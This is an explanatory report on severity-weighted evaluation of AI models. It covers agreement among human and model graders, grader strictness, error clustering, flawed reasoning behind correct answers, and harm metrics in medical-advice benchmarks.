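These are averages, and a single test can go much better or worse. The grader has a 40% chance of labeling all 18 of A's slips correctly, which would keep A's score at 48. It has a 23% chance of making two or more mistakes, which would raise A's score to at least 96 and put A behind C, if C's labels are correct. Mistakes in the other direction offset little of this because A made only one fabrication. If the grader also mislabels 5% of fabrications as slips, A's expected total falls by only 1.2 points.

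### Agreement on rubric items

Two graders who fail nearly every answer will usually agree even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement on labels, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used kappa to compare GPT-5.6, the model grader for *MA-Bench*, with four trained military planners. The planners gave 190 pass-or-fail verdicts on rubric items, splitting two against two on 26 and reaching a majority on the other 164.

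| Importance of item | Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 51 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Important | 47 | 85% | 0.65 |
| Slightly important | 24 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Detrimental | 20 | 70% | 0.37 |
| Critically detrimental | 22 | 64% | 0.21 |

The rubric already set each item's importance, so the graders could disagree only about whether a brief passed it. On the critically detrimental items, the planners' majority vote was a fail 91% of the time, while the model grader gave a fail 55% of the time. Two graders giving fails at those rates would agree on about 54% of items by chance, so the observed agreement of 64% is poor.

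Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues blame the wording of these items, which describe mistakes. A "pass" therefore means that the brief contains the mistake, which is easy to misread. Thirteen items had the opposite wording, and the researchers corrected them before grading the benchmark. The planners gave their verdicts before the correction, so it isn't clear how much it helped. The wording can't explain why kappa falls from 0.83 to 0.49 across the three kinds of positive item, though some of that fall could be chance because there were so few verdicts.

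The four planners didn't agree closely with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.42, and it was 0.41 with the model added as a fifth grader. The model disagreed with the planners about as much as they disagreed among themselves.

Graders can agree more on the items that count most than on minor ones. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked reports from three AI research systems against 931 rubric items. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48 on optional details, 0.57 on supporting points and 0.53 on core findings. For one of the systems, Gemini Deep Research, kappa was 0.42 on optional details and only 0.31 on core findings. These figures only compare the two models with each other, so both could be wrong even where they agree.

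### Agreement on severity itself

*ERRORQUAKE* measures how closely graders agree when they rate an error's severity on its scale from 0 to 4. It uses the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the graders. The correlation was 0.66 for a single person and 0.37 for a single model. Averaging the graders' scores raised it to 0.85 for three people and 0.55 for two models.

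The true gap may be smaller, because the people rated 519 answers chosen to cover the whole range of severity, and a wider range raises this statistic. The model figure comes from about 60,000 answers not chosen this way.

Model graders also tended to overstate how severe errors were. In a manual check, 33.5% of the answers they had scored 2.0, the top of the range for moderate errors, deserved a lower score, compared with 13.7% for human graders. Grading mistakes that are mostly in one direction distort a weighted total more than random ones, because they don't average out over more questions.

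### Which errors people and models consider worse

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, compared how people and models rank types of error by severity. They wrote Chinese descriptions of pictures, each with one wrong detail, which was either a person's age or gender or the colour or type of a piece of clothing. Twenty-five students rated each description from 0 to 100, comparing it either with the picture or with a correct description. Four language models did the same, though two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, worked only from text.

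People rated gender errors the worst, followed by colour, age and clothing type. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models rated age errors worse than colour errors. That difference in order could be chance, but the gap between the two scores also differed. People scored descriptions with a colour error 16 points lower than those with an age error, while these three models scored the two within five points of each other. The models would therefore rate a system that often got colours wrong more favourably than people would.

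ByteDance's Doubao broadly matched the human order, but many of the differences between its scores were too small to be reliable. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest correlation with people's scores in the text version, 0.78, but it underrated colour errors, which the correlation alone would not show.

People also don't rank types of error in one fixed order. In an earlier experiment, from 2020, participants judged colour errors the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. They took part online and saw the correct description alongside the picture, which may explain why their order differed. Both experiments used picture descriptions, and people may agree more or less about errors in reasoning.

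### Disputes about the marking rule

Graders can also disagree because they follow different rules. *RealMath-Eval* compares model graders with human experts on 224 exam answers by high school students. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 answers. In 26 of those cases, they disagreed about how severe an error was. After a calculation error, Gemini tended to give credit for later work that followed from the wrong number, while the experts deducted marks as the rubric required.

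Giving that credit is a reasonable practice, but the rubric didn't include it. When a second expert used the same rubric to re-mark 50 of the answers, 82% of the marks matched exactly and none differed by two points or more. Gemini matched the experts exactly on only 38% of the students' answers, but on 68% of solutions written by language models, which are what most benchmarks contain.

### Strictness and order

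If a grader adds 10 points to every model's penalty, all the scores get worse but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when graders disagree about which errors are worse, even if they are equally strict on average.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, found both kinds of difference among five models that scored 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. Gemma3-27B was the strictest, averaging 0.158, and Ministral-14B was the most lenient, averaging 0.072. Ministral had also written the answers, which may have made it more lenient. But the two models' scores correlated at 0.53, the highest of any pair, so they broadly agreed on which answers were worse.

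Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave an average score of 0.110, close to the panel's average of 0.108, so a check of overall strictness would have found nothing unusual. Yet it scored harm from false or incomplete information at 0.40 times the panel's average, and psychological and economic harm at about 1.5 times. Ranking models with this grader alone would favour those that get facts wrong in a reassuring tone. The study compared the graders with one another rather than with doctors, so its results can't show which of them was right.

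A grader who is equally strict with every model can still change the ranking if the strictness affects only some severity levels. For example, a grader who calls every wrong method critical raises the penalty for that error from 5 to 25, which changes the scale from 1/5/25 to 1/25/25. In the four-model example, this puts D ahead of C.

On real benchmarks, differences in graders' strictness have mostly not changed how models rank. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had two additional model graders mark the same 216 briefs, written by ten models. Claude Opus 5 scored every model 0.06 to 0.12 higher than GPT-5.6 did, and the two rankings had a Spearman's rho of 0.94. The researchers say the order was preserved, though GPT-6 Astra moved ahead of GLM-5.3 under both additional graders.

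Leniency varied more between systems in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison. Gemini 3 Flash scored all three research systems higher than Claude did, by 0.15 for OpenAI's system but only 0.04 for Grok's. Both graders ranked the systems in the same order overall, but OpenAI's lead over Grok was 0.04 with Claude as grader and 0.15 with Gemini. On individual questions, the two graders agreed on the full order for only 15 of 65.

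In the largest measurement of strictness, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 below, a gap of 219 points. Yet all 12 models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, and disagreements about particular essays, which can change the order of the essays, accounted for 14.3%.

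Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting data. In one test, correcting for strictness had no demonstrable effect on the order of a leaderboard that ranked graders by their agreement with human marks. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the measure of agreement used, well short of the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could detect only large effects and did not rank the writers of the essays, so it provides little evidence about whether strict graders would reorder the models they grade.

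Strictness matters when different graders mark different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A benchmark that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would make newer models look worse than older ones of the same quality.

### Reducing the effect of grading mistakes

Using several graders reduces random disagreement. If *k* graders make independent mistakes and each has a reliability of *r*, their average has a reliability of

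*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Based on the figures in *ERRORQUAKE*, ten model graders would be about as reliable as three people. But real model graders probably share some mistakes. If they all exaggerate moderate errors, their average will too. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use the median of their five graders, which protects against one or two outliers but not against a shared bias. Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. Sunkavalli found that repetition made scores more consistent but not more accurate.

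The rule for combining graders' scores also affects the results. *ERRORQUAKE* counts pairs of models that have similar accuracy but clearly different patterns of severity. It finds 7 such pairs when it uses only the first grader's scores and 58 when it takes the milder of two scores.

Another remedy, showing graders worked examples with the correct marks, has so far brought modest gains. On university chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch raised a model grader's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% with five examples. Of 819 decisions, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. In *RealMath-Eval*, the two best graders stayed below 40% exact agreement even when given two marked answers to the same problem. For severity labels, the most useful examples are probably those close to a boundary, such as the worst minor error and the mildest major one.

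Evaluators can also use human-marked answers to adjust a grader's scores afterward. Sunkavalli estimated each model's average bias from 100 marked essays and subtracted it. This reduced the typical error (the root mean square) from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays reduced it to 167. The adjustment removes overall strictness but leaves disagreement about individual essays, which is reflected in the remaining error.

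Graders have fewer boundaries to disagree about when there are fewer severity levels, but merging levels also changes the penalties. If the penalty is 1 point for both slips and wrong methods and still 25 for fabrications, Model B moves from last place to second. Graders who still disagree about an answer's severity are then choosing between a 1-point and a 25-point penalty.

The evidence on coarse scales is mixed. OLMo-32B, one of the five graders in *No-Harm-Jury*, used three values for 98.5% of its scores but was still second best at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. This test favours OLMo, though, because the panel's median defined which answers were harmful, and OLMo's score often matched the median. In *ERRORQUAKE*, reducing the scale from nine levels to seven produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and reducing it to five lowered the correlation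 to 0.16. Those rankings used an index of how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. The index probably depends on a fine scale more than a weighted total does.

Publishing the raw labels lets other people find and correct graders' mistakes, though it doesn't make graders agree. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released every verdict with the grader's evidence for it. Evaluators who use several graders should publish each one's labels separately, because a single agreed label hides where the graders disagreed.

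If experts relabel a random sample, an evaluator can estimate how often the grader confuses two levels and correct the counts. Suppose a grader records 171 slips and 19 fabrications, and the sample shows that it mistakes 5% of slips for fabrications but never the reverse. The best estimate of the true number of slips is 171 ÷ 0.95 = 180, which implies that nine of the 19 recorded fabrications were slips. With a penalty of 1 for a slip and 25 for a fabrication, the correction lowers the total penalty from 646 to 430.

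Rechecking every label at the most severe level often takes less work and is more exact. Here the evaluator would recheck 19 errors instead of 190 and would find all nine errors wrongly labeled as fabrications. This would miss fabrications that the grader labeled as slips, so the evaluator should also recheck a sample of the milder labels.

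## Weighted scores and final-answer accuracy

An evaluator can average a model's penalties in three ways:

- **Penalty per question** divides the total penalty by the number of questions. It falls if the model makes fewer errors or milder ones.
- **Penalty per wrong answer** counts only wrong answers. It describes how bad the model's failures are, however often it fails.
- **Penalty per right answer** counts flawed reasoning that still led to the correct answer.

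The error rate is the share of wrong answers, so

penalty per question = error rate × penalty per wrong answer + accuracy × penalty per right answer.

In the four-model example, right answers contain no errors, so the last term is zero. At 1/5/25, the other figures are:

| Model | Accuracy | Penalty per question | Penalty per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| B | 86% | 0.94 | 6.7 |
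| C | 83% | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| D | 78% | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| D with ten fewer slips | 88% | 0.68 | 5.7 |

The last row shows that a model's penalty per wrong answer can rise even when the model only improves. If Model D stops making ten of its 18 slips, its accuracy rises and its penalty per question falls, but its penalty per wrong answer rises from 78 ÷ 22 = 3.5 to 68 ÷ 12 = 5.7. This happens whenever a model stops making errors whose penalty is below its current average per wrong answer. Ten more slips would have lowered D's average to 88 ÷ 32 = 2.75.

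Penalty per wrong answer is therefore a fair way to compare models only when their accuracy is about the same. In that case, if right answers carry no penalties, it ranks the models in the same order as penalty per question.

### Equal accuracy, different severity

*ERRORQUAKE* makes this kind of comparison among 21 open models, which anyone can download, using 10,000 factual questions. It summarizes each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

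log₁₀(number of errors of severity *m* or worse) = *a* − *b* × *m*.

If *b* is 1, each extra point on the severity scale cuts the number of errors to a tenth. If *b* is lower, the number falls more slowly, so severe errors make up a larger share. With model judges, 31 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of *b*.

The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2, with a *b* of 0.655, and Ministral-14B, with a *b* of 1.122. Both got about 59% of the questions wrong, so DeepSeek's lower *b* should mean that its errors are more severe. The paper's counts don't support this. They are shown here per 1,000 questions, with two other models for comparison.

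| Model | Error rate | *b* | Severity 1.5+ | 2.0+ | 2.5+ | 3.0+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 150 | 69 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 208 | 100 | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 122 | 56 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 58.9% | 0.906 | 296 | 161 | 18.2 | 7.6 |

DeepSeek made fewer errors than Ministral at severity 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 or worse. They made the same number of major errors (3.0 or worse), about 17 each in roughly 4,000 answers. Almost any set of penalties that rises with severity would put DeepSeek ahead.

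The index gives the opposite impression because it uses a different starting point for each model. In the full results, the paper fits DeepSeek's slope to all errors of 0.5 or worse, but Ministral's only to those of 2.5 or worse, where the error counts fall faster. When the paper also fits Ministral's slope from 0.5, *b* is 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's.

The other two models in the table better support the broader claim that models with equal accuracy can differ in how severe their errors are. Mistral Medium 3 made nearly three times as many errors of severity 2.0 or worse as Qwen3-Next-80B. However, the judges overstated the severity of 15% to 55% of errors at that level, depending on the model, so the true gap could be smaller. Mistral also made about 30 major errors, compared with Qwen's 13. In the paper's direct comparison of major-error counts, without fitting a slope, 58 pairs of models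 with similar accuracy differed significantly.

The paper attributes its headline count of 85 pairs to human scoring. But people rated only 519 answers from 15 models, which make 105 pairs, not 210. The paper also mentions human scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it cites for them contains only results from model judges. The 31 pairs found by model judges are better documented, although that number also depends on the starting point. If every model has the same starting point, there are 38 pairs when it is 2.0 and only two when it is 3.0.

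The finding that larger models' errors are more severe is even less robust. Among 14 models, the correlation between size and *b* is −0.56 when each model has its own starting point and +0.84 when all start at 1.5. Small models had the highest rates of major errors per question. Gemma-3-4B made 63 per 1,000 questions, about 19 times as many as Qwen3-Next-80B, although its recorded error rate was only 39%.

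Gemma's figures suggest that a more accurate model can make worse mistakes, but the scoring may partly explain this result. The second judge often returned no score for small models. For one of them, Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers had two scores.

*ERRORQUAKE* recommends publishing *b* alongside the error rate. Each model's error profile would be more useful because, unlike *b*, it doesn't depend on a starting point. The ranking by *b* also changes greatly when the severity scale is coarser, as described in the earlier discussion of graders.

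### How errors cluster

Two models with equal accuracy can also get different scores because of where their errors fall. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, tested eight models on Vietnam's school-leaving exam, using the official marking rules. In one part of the exam, each question has four statements to mark true or false:

| Statements judged correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
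|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The scoring deducts half a mark for the first error in a question, then 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 for the next three. Several errors in one question therefore lose fewer marks than the same number spread across different questions.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged 93.5% of the statements correctly, making 22 errors in 336 statements across 84 questions. If each error had been in a different question, it would have lost 11 marks and averaged 0.869 per question. If it had misjudged all four statements in five questions and two in a sixth, it would have lost 5.75 marks and averaged 0.932. Its actual average was 0.881. Qwen3.5-27B made 25 errors but averaged slightly more, 0.884, because more of its errors were in the same questions.

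Scoring by the official rule instead of giving 0.25 for each correct statement lowered Qwen from the 90th to the 77th percentile of the 481,293 students who took the 2025 history exam.

A guesser can also outscore a model that gets the same number of statements right, if the guesser's correct answers are concentrated in certain questions. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen judged 11 of 16 statements correctly, with 3, 2, 3 and 3 correct in the four questions, and earned 1.75 marks. A guesser who gave the same four answers to every question also got 11 right, but with 2, 4, 1 and 4 correct, and earned 2.35 marks.

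The Vietnamese scale doesn't measure severity, because it deducts as much for an error about a trivial fact as for one about an important fact. But it does account for how errors are grouped, which matters for severity scores too. A company that has to throw away any report containing an error would rather have 22 errors in six reports than one error in each of 22 reports. A plain sum of penalties doesn't reflect this difference, so the Vietnamese scale is closer to what the company needs.

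### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

Measuring the penalty per right answer means checking the reasoning in answers that an ordinary benchmark would simply mark correct. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, did this for 14 models on 150 mathematics problems. The models produced 2,100 solutions, of which 996 had the right answer. A model judge compared each step with a short list of steps that a correct solution needs, and a formula turned the results into a score:

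process score = 10 × share of valid steps − length penalty − first-error penalty.

The length penalty is up to 3 points and applies when a solution has more or fewer steps than the reference. The first-error penalty is up to 5 points and is larger for earlier errors. The score can't fall below zero.

The scores of the 996 solutions formed two clusters. Zheng and colleagues describe the 66 solutions (6.6%) that scored 3 or less as "lucky guesses". That label may be too harsh for some of them. A five-step solution with an error only in the first step gets 8 points for its valid steps and loses 5 for the early error, which leaves 3 even if the model noticed and corrected the mistake. The clusters may also partly reflect length, because a flawless ten-step solution gets only 7 if the reference has five steps.

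The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human marks. A version given the correct final answer but not the list of steps agreed with people better than the version given the list. The researchers suggest that the first version accepted more of the valid solutions that took a different route. The 6.6% is therefore a rough estimate of how often a right answer rests on bad reasoning.

Arithmetic is easier to check reliably. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) used programs to generate 2,250 engineering problems from 150 templates and compute every intermediate value. Another program then recalculated the arithmetic in each model's solution. An expert reviewed 189 of the errors it flagged and confirmed 171.

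DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same final-answer accuracy, at 98.8% and 98.7%. But the program flagged at least one calculation in 14.3% of Claude's correct answers and only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Claude showed about 60% more calculations per solution, which gave it more chances to make a visible error but can't explain a gap this large.

If each correct answer with a flagged slip carried a one-point penalty, Claude's correct answers would add 0.14 points per question. Only about 1.3% of its answers are wrong, so they would need an average penalty of about 11 points to add as much. For a highly accurate model, whether to count flaws in correct answers can therefore matter more than the choice between 1/2/3 and 1/5/25.

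Mistakes in a model's working may not deserve any penalty when the final answer is correct. Some are only rounding errors, and none of them affect someone who uses just the final answer, though they might mislead a student who learns from the working. Evaluators should report this penalty separately so that readers can exclude it.

The program also misses more serious flaws. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers, their automatic checks caught none. A model with few flagged arithmetic errors may therefore still reason unsoundly.

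### Which mistakes make answers wrong

Gull and colleagues also had three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models. Most were calculation slips. Conceptual errors, such as a wrong formula or setup, were more common on harder problems than on easy ones, and most common in gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the 11 models in the study.

If nearly every error on an easy benchmark is a slip, a weighted score adds little to accuracy. The weighted total is close to the number of wrong answers multiplied by a constant, so it ranks models much as accuracy does. Harder problems produce more wrong methods, so the weights can have more effect. A model's penalty per wrong answer could also rise just because the test was harder, so evaluators shouldn't compare that figure across benchmarks.

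Wrong answers also differ in how much correct work they contain. The wrong answers of the four lowest-scoring models contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate values in the reference solutions. For some models, up to about a quarter of the wrong answers contained every intermediate value. Such an answer would be much easier to repair than one based on the wrong formula.

### Harm in medical advice

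The reason to look beyond accuracy is clearest in medicine, where a wrong answer can harm a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems' advice on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated many possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting them would cause. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

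In the current version of the benchmark, systems made at least one severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A plan that recommended nothing would contain a severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Multiple-choice exams rarely reveal such omissions because they list the right action among the options.

The omission rates may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it but didn't state it. They also say that models and doctors may not have treated every item of counselling and follow-up as part of the task.

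An earlier version of the study compared 31 models' severity-weighted safety scores with their results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The safety scores didn't correlate significantly with results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so a hospital couldn't use MedQA results to choose the safest model.

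These correlations don't show that severity weighting changed the ranking, because writing a complete plan for a patient is a different task from answering exam questions. The rankings might differ just as much if every error in the plans had the same penalty. Scoring the same plans with equal weights would test this directly. Weighting could have a small effect, as it did in *MA-Bench*, where weighted and unweighted rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Wu and colleagues chose their current weights, 1/8/24 for mild, moderate and severe harm, by searching for a stable ranking rather than by estimating harm to patients.

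The clustering of errors also affects how models compare with recommending nothing. In the earlier version, the two models with the highest number of severe errors made about 40 each across the 100 cases, while recommending nothing would have produced 29. Recommending nothing was therefore better than the worst models by total severe errors. But it was worse than every model by the share of patients at risk, because its errors were spread over about 29% of the cases and no model made severe errors in more than about 22%.

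### Few errors near the ceiling

As accuracy approaches 100%, few errors remain for estimating severity. Suppose Model E averages 14 slips, four wrong-method errors and two fabrications on a 1,000-question test, and Model F averages half as many of each. F is better under any weights. If errors occur independently, F will have more wrong answers than E in only about 3% of tests. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, however, F will have the worse weighted score in about 17% of tests, because one or two extra fabrications can outweigh its lower counts of slips and wrong-method errors. The weighted comparison would need nearly four times as many questions to be as reliable as the accuracy comparison.

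With ten times as many errors of each kind, the weighted score would rank the two models wrongly in fewer than 1% of tests. Severity weights are therefore more reliable on difficult tests, where models still make many errors.

The five most accurate models in *ENGTRACE* were close to the maximum accuracy, and only three of the ten pairs among them differed clearly. Across 11,250 responses, they gave 126 wrong answers, not counting partly correct or unreadable ones. Of these, 38 were within 0.2% of the correct value but lacked the precision the question required, and another five were formulas from a single template. That leaves 83 wrong answers, or about 17 per model, to divide among severity levels.

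Technical failures can now affect a ranking more than reasoning errors. GLM-5.3 came seventh in accuracy, but 99 of its responses were empty because the model reached its output limit. It would rank first if only responses with an answer counted. An empty response is still a failure for the user, but it needs its own category because it differs from a wrong formula.

An evaluator can easily read too much into a few errors on the Vietnamese exam. Nguyen and colleagues write that the marks lost through clustering still distinguish the best models when their total marks are nearly equal. Claude Opus 5 lost 0.024 marks per question in this way and GPT-5.5 lost 0.020, a difference of about a third of a mark over 84 questions. That difference is based on nine errors by one model and 11 by the other, and most of it could have disappeared if a single error had fallen in a different question.

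Testing a system on variants of the same question adds less information than testing it on unrelated questions, because its results on the variants tend to be alike. Wu and colleagues tested each medical case in its original form and in ten variants, 1,100 versions in all. Given the correlations they report, these contain about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases. A severe-error rate of 2.9% is then equivalent to only three to five independent failures.

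Adding harder questions would produce more errors, but a larger share of them would probably be conceptual. The evaluator would learn more about how the model fails on hard problems but may learn little about how it fails in everyday use. If everyday failures matter most, the evaluator has to collect more everyday questions, even though the model will answer most of them correctly.

### Which figure should come first

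*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for keeping accuracy as the main measure. The researchers asked AI agents to draw scientific conclusions from raw data about tissues and tumours, and a program marked each conclusion right or wrong. Model judges also scored the agents' work with a rubric, but the researchers treated these scores as secondary because they change with the wording of the judge's prompt. The rubric also reflects the researchers' own view of how to solve the task, and an agent might find a valid route that they hadn't considered.

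Successful runs averaged 72.2% on the rubric and failed runs 45.8%, so the rubric measured something relevant. But only 34.2% of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score reached the right conclusion. Ranking agents by the rubric could therefore favour one that does most of the work well but gets the conclusion wrong. The four judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, so inconsistent grading doesn't explain the gap between high rubric scores and correct conclusions.

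The rubric was still useful because few runs passed, so pass rates alone could hardly separate the agents or show where they went wrong. Diks and colleagues scored 792 runs this way, of which 47 passed, and the best agents passed 11% of their attempts.

The main argument against using accuracy as the headline score is that readers may assume equally accurate models are equally risky. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B would look interchangeable, although one made more than twice as many major errors as the other. Accuracy also makes little sense for a treatment plan, which can include ten good recommendations and still have one dangerous omission. Wu and colleagues call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" for this reason.

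For questions with a single answer that a program can check, accuracy is still the better headline metric. It needs no penalty weights, and it is less noisy than a weighted score when scores are close to the maximum. Evaluators should publish each model's error profile beside it and separately list flaws in responses that reach the right answer. Open-ended advice has no final answer to mark, so the share of cases with a severe error is a better headline metric there. Readers can also understand that figure without knowing any weights.

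A hospital could also set a maximum rate of severe errors and choose the most useful system among those that meet it. This avoids deciding how many minor errors equal a severe one, but the test has to be large enough to show that a system meets the limit. A system that makes no severe errors in 100 unrelated cases could still have a true rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need to make no severe errors in about 3,000 cases.
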